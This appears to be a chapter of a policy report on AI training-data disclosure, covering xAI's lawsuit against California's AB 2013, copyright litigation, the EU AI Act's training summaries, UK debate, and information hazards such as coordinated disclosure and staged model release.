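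xAI's claim that consumers gain nothing goes too far. Hattingh lists several uses for the information. The dates of collection show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, for instance, and the sources can help researchers look for bias or for signs that benchmark questions leaked into the training data. xAI says buyers should judge models by their performance, but such leaks make the published scores less trustworthy. A general summary will rarely reveal a leak, though. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest is less immediate than it is in food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might meet part of it.

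xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and is unconstitutionally vague. Its lawyers wrote that the company could not know whether a summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

### Why the judge refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He did agree that the company had the right to sue, because it had disclosed only a little and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

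On the property claim, he accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It explained why a developer might want to hide the name of a website, but did not show that it had such a secret itself.

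A company cannot describe a secret in a public court document without losing it. But courts can let companies file confidential evidence under seal, so xAI could have asked to show the judge specific examples without publishing them.

xAI came closest to success on speech. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests applies:

| Test | What California must show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
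| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985), for factual and uncontroversial commercial statements | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

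According to PPC Land, Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing products. He thought it "strained credulity" to argue that no consumer could use the information. xAI had said that the state's real aim was to remove data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he traced this phrase to a trade union federation that supported the bill. He left open whether the law requires more than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but that this was not enough for an injunction.

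He also rejected the vagueness claim for now. xAI said the law should have defined "dataset", but the company used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

### Whether the posted summaries give anything away

OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for facts at that level of detail to be trade secrets. For example, a developer that has invented a better way to filter data can say that it filters its data without revealing the method.

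xAI has not claimed that its own disclosure gave away any secrets, only that the state might demand more. It had published similar information before: its model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, lists public internet data, data that third parties produced for xAI, data from users or contractors, and data it generated internally. A competitor could have guessed all four.

Rivals may learn a little more from the summaries over time, because developers must update them for new models and major changes. By comparing versions, a rival could see when a company first used synthetic data or licensed a new kind of source, but not how well the change had worked.

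The posted summaries probably expose no important secrets, but they give the public little information. xAI will find it very hard to prove a taking if the attorney general accepts summaries this broad. Its claim will be stronger if he demands the names of individual sources or the size of each dataset, which would also be more useful to researchers. Copyright lawsuits give developers a separate reason to keep their answers short.

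### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that factual information for people choosing a model is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

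Several outside groups supported the state in July, including the Knight Institute, which works on free speech. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and organisations answered xAI's speech arguments one by one. xAI says that speech is commercial only if it proposes a transaction, and that the company has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The groups reply that hardly any company wants to print health warnings, yet courts regularly treat them as commercial speech.

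xAI also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a Californian law on social media reports. That law required companies to say whether and how they moderated politically contested kinds of content, which would have revealed their opinions. A count of data points expresses no opinion, so the groups seem right that the cases differ. xAI has a slightly better argument about the duty to explain how data serve the model's "intended purpose", because this asks a company for its reasons as well as for facts.

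The groups call AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and complain that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients in its trade secret argument. xAI's position is less contradictory than they suggest, because an ingredient list can be ordinary commercial speech and still contain a trade secret. In *Reilly*, the tobacco companies won a case about ingredients. The comparison helps California on the speech claim but does not answer the property claim.

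Another case could change the rules for both questions. Judge Bernal relied partly on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling (PhRMA, 2026). Among other things, it asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect the law to protect their trade secrets from disclosure. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its view (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). AI was barely regulated when xAI began, so a ruling that depends on heavy regulation would be of limited help to California.

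A win for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would probably affect AB 2013 more than other AI laws. A broad free-speech ruling could threaten almost any compulsory disclosure, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. But the Ninth Circuit need not treat all such duties alike. In a November 2026 case on climate reporting, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

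The court scheduled oral argument in xAI's case for 18 November 2026, and appeals courts often take months to rule after argument. If xAI loses, it can still return to Judge Bernal with the evidence about particular datasets that he found missing the first time.

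## How do claims to ownership of training data affect what developers reveal?

Much of a developer's training data belongs to other people. An owner who learns that a developer used their work may sue or ask for a fee, so developers have a reason to keep their sources secret even when no competitor would gain from knowing them.

### Who owns the data

| Owner | What they could do with a disclosure | What they could lose by one |
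|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder, such as a novelist or newspaper | Sue, ask for payment or block further copying | Little, unless it leads readers to pirated copies |
| Person whose details are in the data | Ask the developer to delete or correct them | Privacy, if the developer publishes the data itself |
| Business that licenses data to developers | Check that the developer keeps to the contract | Bargaining power, if other customers learn the price |
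| Chatbot user whose conversations the developer reuses | Change a setting or switch to another chatbot | Privacy, if anyone publishes the conversations |

The same text can have several owners. Suppose a woman describes her brother's illness on a forum, and the forum sells its posts to a developer. She might want the developer to name the forum so she can ask for a share of the money. Her brother would not want anyone to republish the post, and the forum would want to keep the price secret.

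Licensing deals do not always involve the people who did the work. In 2024 academics complained that the publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to their writing without telling them.

Users mainly need to know what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic used to train on conversations in its Claude app only if users switched this on. In August 2025 it announced that it might train on them unless users switched this off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

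### What it costs to name a source

American law lets copyright owners claim $750 to $30,000 per registered work without proving loss, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The total becomes very large when a developer has copied a whole library.

Suppose two developers each train on the same 100,000 books without permission, and a successful claim would cost $3,000 a book, or $300 million in total. One developer names the books, which gives it a 50% chance of having to pay, while the other says nothing and has a 10% chance. Naming the books therefore raises the expected cost from $30 million to $150 million.

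Staying silent about training data also makes licensing less attractive to developers. If the owners had offered a licence for $50 million, the first developer would have saved money by buying it, but the second would not. The difference shrinks if courts decide that the training was lawful, because a developer that names the books then faces much less liability.

Meta's experience fits this account. In February 2023, its paper on the first LLaMA model listed the training data, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books. In July, three authors sued Meta and cited the paper in their complaint. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the lawsuit, but its lawyers could have foreseen the risk. In January, artists had already sued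 Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that anyone could search for their own pictures.

### What came out only in court

In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. Through discovery, the writers who sued Meta learned that it had also downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library. Internal messages showed that Meta's staff had planned not to disclose this.

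The case against Anthropic went similarly. The authors first relied on a 2021 research paper in which the company said it had used a dataset containing Books3. Discovery then revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from other collections. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without consent. He also found that buying and scanning printed books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

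Anthropic's largest cost in the case came from how it had obtained the books. Neither the label "books" nor a complete list of titles would have revealed this.

The law on training itself is still unsettled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another Californian judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market, but he said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal service Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

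### Whether lawsuits made developers more secretive

Lawsuits probably did not start developers' secrecy about training data. OpenAI declined to reveal what data GPT-4 was trained on in March 2023, three months before novelists first sued it, although programmers had already sued over its coding tool. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future, attributes the shift toward secrecy to competition.

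More recent evidence points to legal risk. In August 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab examined 39 official summaries of training data and found that none mentioned a data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries do not name any website it scraped.

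In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic discloses that some of Claude Opus 5's training data comes from "acquired physical texts". This is close to the only way of getting books without a licence that Judge Alsup had approved. It may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if developers are more willing to disclose a source once a court has cleared it.

IBM faces the same law and still names its licensed sources, but a company that avoids pirated books has less to fear from naming its sources. Nobody has measured how much of developers' secrecy comes from lawsuits and how much from competition. Legal risk better explains secrecy about well-known websites and books, since every competitor already has them, while competition better explains secrecy about the proportions in which developers mix their data.

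### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act tries to remove the advantage of staying silent by making every developer disclose. Article 53 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

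The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers must fill in:

| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Websites it scraped | Names of its crawlers (the programs that copy pages), dates, kinds of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning over 3% of all the public data of that type used in training |
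| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

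The Commission protects trade secrets by asking for less detail where the data is less public. It asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the contract and already know their data is being used. This reasoning works for a newspaper but not for academics published by Taylor & Francis, who are not parties to the publisher's contracts. Developers also don't have to reveal the proportions of different sources in their training data, and they report its size only in very broad bands. The highest band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters all fall into it.

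The list of domains is the most useful part for owners. If Tern's maker had scraped two million domains, it would have to name the 200,000 that supplied the most content. Those would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a poet's small website. For the domains left out, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners on request whether they used a site.

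Open Future had campaigned for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it complains that the Commission weakened this proposal.

### How the published summaries compare

For months the largest developers published nothing in the required form. In January 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

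Most of the missing companies published summaries that summer. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same Dublin group, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Its researchers grade each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for its usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. These are the entries for three leading models:

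| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites scraped | Kinds of site, such as patent archives | Kinds of site, plus endings such as ".com" | Sectors, such as education and law |
| Dates of scraping | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
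| Users' data | ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | Chats with Gemini apps, among others |
| Grades | C+ and D+ | C and D+ | C+ and C |

None of the three summaries gives the list of domains that the template calls for. Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, comes in dated versions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says which it used, so owners cannot look up their own pages. Some answers also avoid the question. The form asks whether the developer has licensed data commercially and offers "yes" or "no", but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds a third box, "Other", and describes "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is a single document covering at least eight models.

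Developers disclose more about how they process training data than about where it comes from. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) page gives Anthropic's summary 90% for transparency on data processing, but 36% on public datasets and 35% on private ones.

Open developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, get the best grades. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) names the datasets behind its Apertus 1.5 model and explains how it filtered them. Its example shows that a developer can fill in the form properly, though a public project has no market position to protect, and this one has less reason to fear a lawsuit because it honoured opt-outs.

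The grades are not legal findings. Blankvoort and colleagues score optional fields as if they were compulsory and skip questions that do not apply. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little information about such data. The lab's list of missing summaries includes four Granite models from IBM, the most open company in the transparency index. The lab calls that list preliminary and says the summaries are hard to find, so IBM's may exist.

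### What rights holders and developers object to

Rights holders object that even a complete summary of training data would not tell them whether a developer used a particular work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that California's AB 2013 has the same limit, since it gives an illustrator leads to follow but no searchable list.

A lack of evidence about training data can decide a case. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He called them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also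 thought that training falls outside the particular right the publisher relied on. His opinion does not bind the court. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family would not have helped the publisher, because it names no websites.

Owners in the EU may also need to know when the developer copied their work. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. A newspaper that opted out in 2023 can't tell from OpenAI's statement that it scraped the web between 2013 and 2026 whether its work was copied before or after the opt-out.

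Developers reply that a list of works would be impractical. Web pages rarely show who owns each text or picture, and no register covers them all. This is a good objection to naming every work, but developers could still name domains, because their crawlers must record which site each page came from. Some confusion about what the law required was genuine at first. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule, and Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out their obligations.

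Their stronger objection is that disclosure would expose them to legal claims. For Tern's maker, a list of 200,000 domains would also be a list of 200,000 possible claimants, and even the weak claims would cost money to answer. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future disputes the commercial risk, arguing that full summaries would mostly show that developers use much the same data. If so, the summaries would tell competitors little, but they could still be useful to lawyers bringing claims.

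### The dispute in Britain

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Most of the creative industries rejected the plan, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose the copyright works they trained on, and the House of Commons removed the requirement each time. The two houses settled on requiring the government to write a report.

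That report came out on 18 March 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the government no longer preferred the opt-out plan but did not choose another, and that it planned to gather more evidence on transparency. The government wrote in its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026) that it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reforms would meet its objectives.

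Britain does not legally require developers to disclose the works used in training, and it has set no date for introducing such a requirement. More than 10,000 people have signed Phelan's petition for one, *Protect creators' rights*. The government answered in August that transparency can help owners assert their rights, but offered only to look at best practice as part of a wider review. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee asked in October when that review would appear and which minister was now responsible for the subject.

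A duty to name works would not solve every owner's problem, because a British owner may also need to know where a developer made its copies. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial, because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. Getty lost most of its other claims and took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes.

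### Why developers should not simply publish the data

Publishing a whole dataset would answer most owners' questions, but it could harm the people described in it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Model training notice* that some of the material it gathers incidentally contains personal information.

In December 2023 a Stanford researcher found that LAION-5B, a public list of almost six billion links to captioned images, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that published it, withdrew the list and issued a cleaned version the following year. Human Rights Watch also found links to family photographs of children, some captioned with the children's names. Outsiders could discover all this only because the list was public, but anyone who downloaded it could also use it to find the pictures. Private datasets may contain similar material that nobody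 outside the company can look for.

Removing users' names from chatbot conversations offers limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box, so their conversations could identify them too.

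One owner's lawsuit can also expose another owner's data. In November 2025, a judge in the news publishers' case against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The users whose conversations were covered by the order had no part in the dispute.

These are good reasons to keep raw data private, but not to withhold the names of websites. The EU's list covers the domains that supplied the most content, so it would rarely include a private person's site.

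### Other ways to inform owners

A lookup service would let owners ask about their own work without the developer publishing the rest of the data. The Anthropic settlement created something similar, since authors could search a list of the books it covered. Books suit this method because most have an ISBN, while photographs are harder to match because one image may exist in dozens of cropped copies. A competitor could try to work out what the data contains by asking about a million websites. The developer can prevent this by answering only people who prove they control a site, as search engines do before showing a site's owner its private statistics. The main weakness is that owners cannot verify a "no", so someone outside the company would need to test the service against the actual training data.

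An opt-out register helps owners who want to stop future copying, because they can use it without knowing who has copied them. Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free licences, wants the EU to create one. In *Key Issues* (2026), it complains that there is no agreed standard and that existing signals are not respected. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a paper funded by Meta, also concludes that opt-outs need a standard machine-readable form. Developers need not lose much data by honouring opt-outs. The makers of the first Apertus model removed 8% of their English data and 4% of the rest, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre. However, an opt-out attached to a website does not cover copies of the work elsewhere or affect models that developers have already trained.

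Summaries of training data by category, such as "news" or "computer code", carry the least legal risk and can help a deployer judge whether a model suits its work, but they are almost useless to an individual data owner. Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that current disclosure laws do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset.

Licensing removes the fear of a lawsuit, but deals mostly involve the largest developers and the largest rights holders, according to Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). The think tank instead proposes a collective payment tied to training, and the French developer Mistral has separately called for a levy. Under such a scheme, naming a source would barely change what a developer owed. Sharing out the money would still require knowing roughly whose work developers use.

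Lawmakers could also discourage developers from staying silent by adopting a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court assumes that a developer trained on a work unless the developer shows that it did not. In the example of the 100,000 books, the silent developer would then be at least as likely to have to pay as the one that named them. Biga lists such a presumption as a barrier to getting data. It would burden small developers with poor records the most. Owners whose work no developer had used could also bring claims, unless they first had to show some sign of copying, such as model output that reproduces their text.

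## Which disclosures could help people misuse a model?

Competitors and copyright owners can use what a developer publishes in ways that cost it money. Criminals could use the same documents to harm other people, which gives developers a reason for secrecy unrelated to profit. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named this problem an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

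The philosopher Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a hazard. So can a general idea, because a skilled person may be able to work out the rest. Even drawing attention to a known danger can add to the risk, because it leaves an attacker fewer possibilities to search. Clumsy attempts to hide something can have the same effect, because an attacker who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable.

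Defenders read publications too, however. A fact that could help an attacker may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more.

### Attackers, defenders and what each would know anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether disclosing research helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science.

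How much a disclosure helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the information anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. To justify publishing, researchers sometimes say that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

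Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, equipment and expertise. Suppose that publishing a paper raises an amateur's chance of carrying out an attack from 0% to 1%, a skilled criminal group's from 10% to 60%, and a state agency's from 90% to 95%. The criminal group gains the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

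Different disclosures could help different people misuse a model. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, ready-made code helps beginners, and a trained model's weights help people who could not afford to train one.

How much a disclosure helps defenders again depends first on whether they already knew the information. A publication may give them a new insight or only alert them to the problem. The benefit then depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

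### Why fixes spread faster in software than in biology

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix usually removes the flaw completely. Many computers install updates automatically, and a website's owner can fix a flaw in the site for every visitor at once.

In a simple model, publishing a flaw reduces the danger only if owners repair enough of the affected systems. Suppose that nobody repairs an unpublished flaw, and that attackers have a probability *q* of finding it themselves. If a researcher publishes it, all attackers learn of it, but owners repair a share *f* of the affected systems. The expected share of systems open to attack is *q* without publication and 1 − *f* with it, so publication reduces the danger when *f* + *q* is greater than 1. If *q* is 30% and owners repair 90% of systems, publication lowers the expected share from 30% to 10%. If they can repair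 only 20%, publication raises it to 80%.

In biology, *f* is often small. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, for example, and even a successful vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be justified where researchers can develop an effective treatment reasonably quickly.

Physical systems can be just as hard to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace the locks.

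AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

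They were writing about research papers. The balance can be better for facts about a finished model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can repair a faulty safeguard for all users at once. It cannot do this for an open-weights model, because it has no control over the copies people have already downloaded.

### Report privately, repair, then publish

Security researchers handle the time between finding a flaw and fixing it through a standard practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company responsible, with enough detail to reproduce it. The company then has a fixed period, typically 90 days, to fix the flaw before the finder publishes it. Many finders publish at the deadline even if the company has not finished.

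The deadline exists because companies may otherwise put off repairs. In the example above, if a private report led to repairs on 90% of systems and the flaw stayed secret, the expected exposure would be only 3% (10% of systems, with a 30% chance that attackers find the flaw). But if the company felt no pressure and repaired only 10% of systems, exposure would be 27%, more than the 10% after publication.

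Someone who finds a flaw can also announce it without explaining it. In 2025 Project Zero, a Google security team, began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product the report concerned and when the deadline would expire. It kept the technical details private until later.

This procedure works quite well for a faulty filter on a hosted AI model. It works less well when the same weakness affects several developers' models, because the finder has to tell all of them. It also works less well when further training only makes a problem rarer, because the repair may never be complete.

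### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI borrowed from this practice in February 2019, when it called the release of its language model GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It had trained four versions and at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

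Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, during those nine months, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to study questions such as how well people could recognise the model's text and how extremists might use it. OpenAI also monitored public forums, where some users discussed misusing GPT-2. These users showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of the release, so OpenAI's warning may have created a small attention hazard.

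Two master's students at Brown University built and published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that anyone could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI did not know before its announcement how soon others would catch up, and it mostly failed to find out afterwards.

Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused, but this does not show that delaying its release prevented misuse. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, and the team acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

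A staged release can end earlier than the developer planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering.

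Some developers now stage access by type of user instead of by model size. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and gave the public the same model with stricter safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first give the model's strongest abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders can use this head start to find and repair flaws. The developers also keep the weights private, so they can withdraw access later, which OpenAI could not do after it published GPT-2.

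### The finding and the operational detail

Most disclosures about a model are much less useful to an attacker than the model itself. The table illustrates five kinds of disclosure using Tern, the invented language model.

| Disclosure | A version that is safe to publish | Detail that could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | "We tested whether Tern helps with biological weapons" | Hardly any |
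| The result | "Tern gives novices some help, but experts little" | The answers that helped |
| The test method | 200 questions, marked by three experts, with safeguards switched off | The most sensitive questions and their correct answers |
| The design of the safeguards | A second program screens conversations about certain subjects | The program's exact rules |
| A weakness not yet repaired | "Some forbidden requests still get through, so do not rely on the filter alone" | The requests that get through |

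In each row, deployers and governments can get most of what they need from the finding, and the danger comes from the operational detail. A deployer has to know that Tern's filter is imperfect so that it can add its own, but it does not need a working example of how to get past the filter.

A finding can help attackers if it reveals a possibility they had not considered. Bostrom points out that demonstrating an atomic bomb helped others simply by showing them that one could be built. Few statements in a system card reveal anything this new. Governments and newspapers have discussed for years whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so attackers learn little from hearing that a developer tested for it.

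Anthropic's system cards follow roughly this division. In September 2026, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic had written in its June card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

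The September card names the cybersecurity tests and gives their results. According to the card, the public version will look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards. It published the accompanying risk report in redacted form.

Outsiders can use this information. MCNAIR reviewed the biological judgement on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. Its reviewers pointed out that the conclusion rests mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. They could work this out without seeing anyone's instructions for a weapon.

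System cards also often leave out basic details that would not help anyone make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for such details, including how many questions a test had, how far the graders agreed, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. In its card for the o3 model, OpenAI did explain that it had turned a published multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions to make it harder. Without that explanation, readers might have compared the score with results from the easier version.

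### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Anthropic handled two cases differently in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other works on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could not use the published details to break into one.

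Much of the industry is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, since the new methods can be tested before everyone depends on them.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptographic mathematics that already protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They also say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. They do not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates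 of discovery.

The framework supports this choice. A remedy exists, but it will spread slowly because organisations have to replace the cryptography in many systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had expected replacing their own to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most other organisations were ready. Defenders can also switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the methods would help attackers much more than defenders.

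Vague disclosure also causes problems. Independent cryptographers cannot check the findings, and a company with hundreds of systems cannot tell from the announcement which to replace first. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings had unsettled markets for a week before the two developers confirmed the flaws. Adversaries also learn from the announcement that the flaws exist and that AI can find them. This was hard to avoid, because organisations need a reason to replace their systems quickly.

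The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), arguing that caution in publishing should not slow research. She calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect deployed systems, but argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open scrutiny and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

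Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second argument. If others are likely to follow, stopping the research would mainly deprive defenders of warning, and keeping the methods secret would give organisations only a limited time, which they would have to use. Her first argument fits less well with what the companies did, since open scrutiny is impossible while the methods stay secret. The two companies cite her to support continuing their research, in which they also have a commercial interest.

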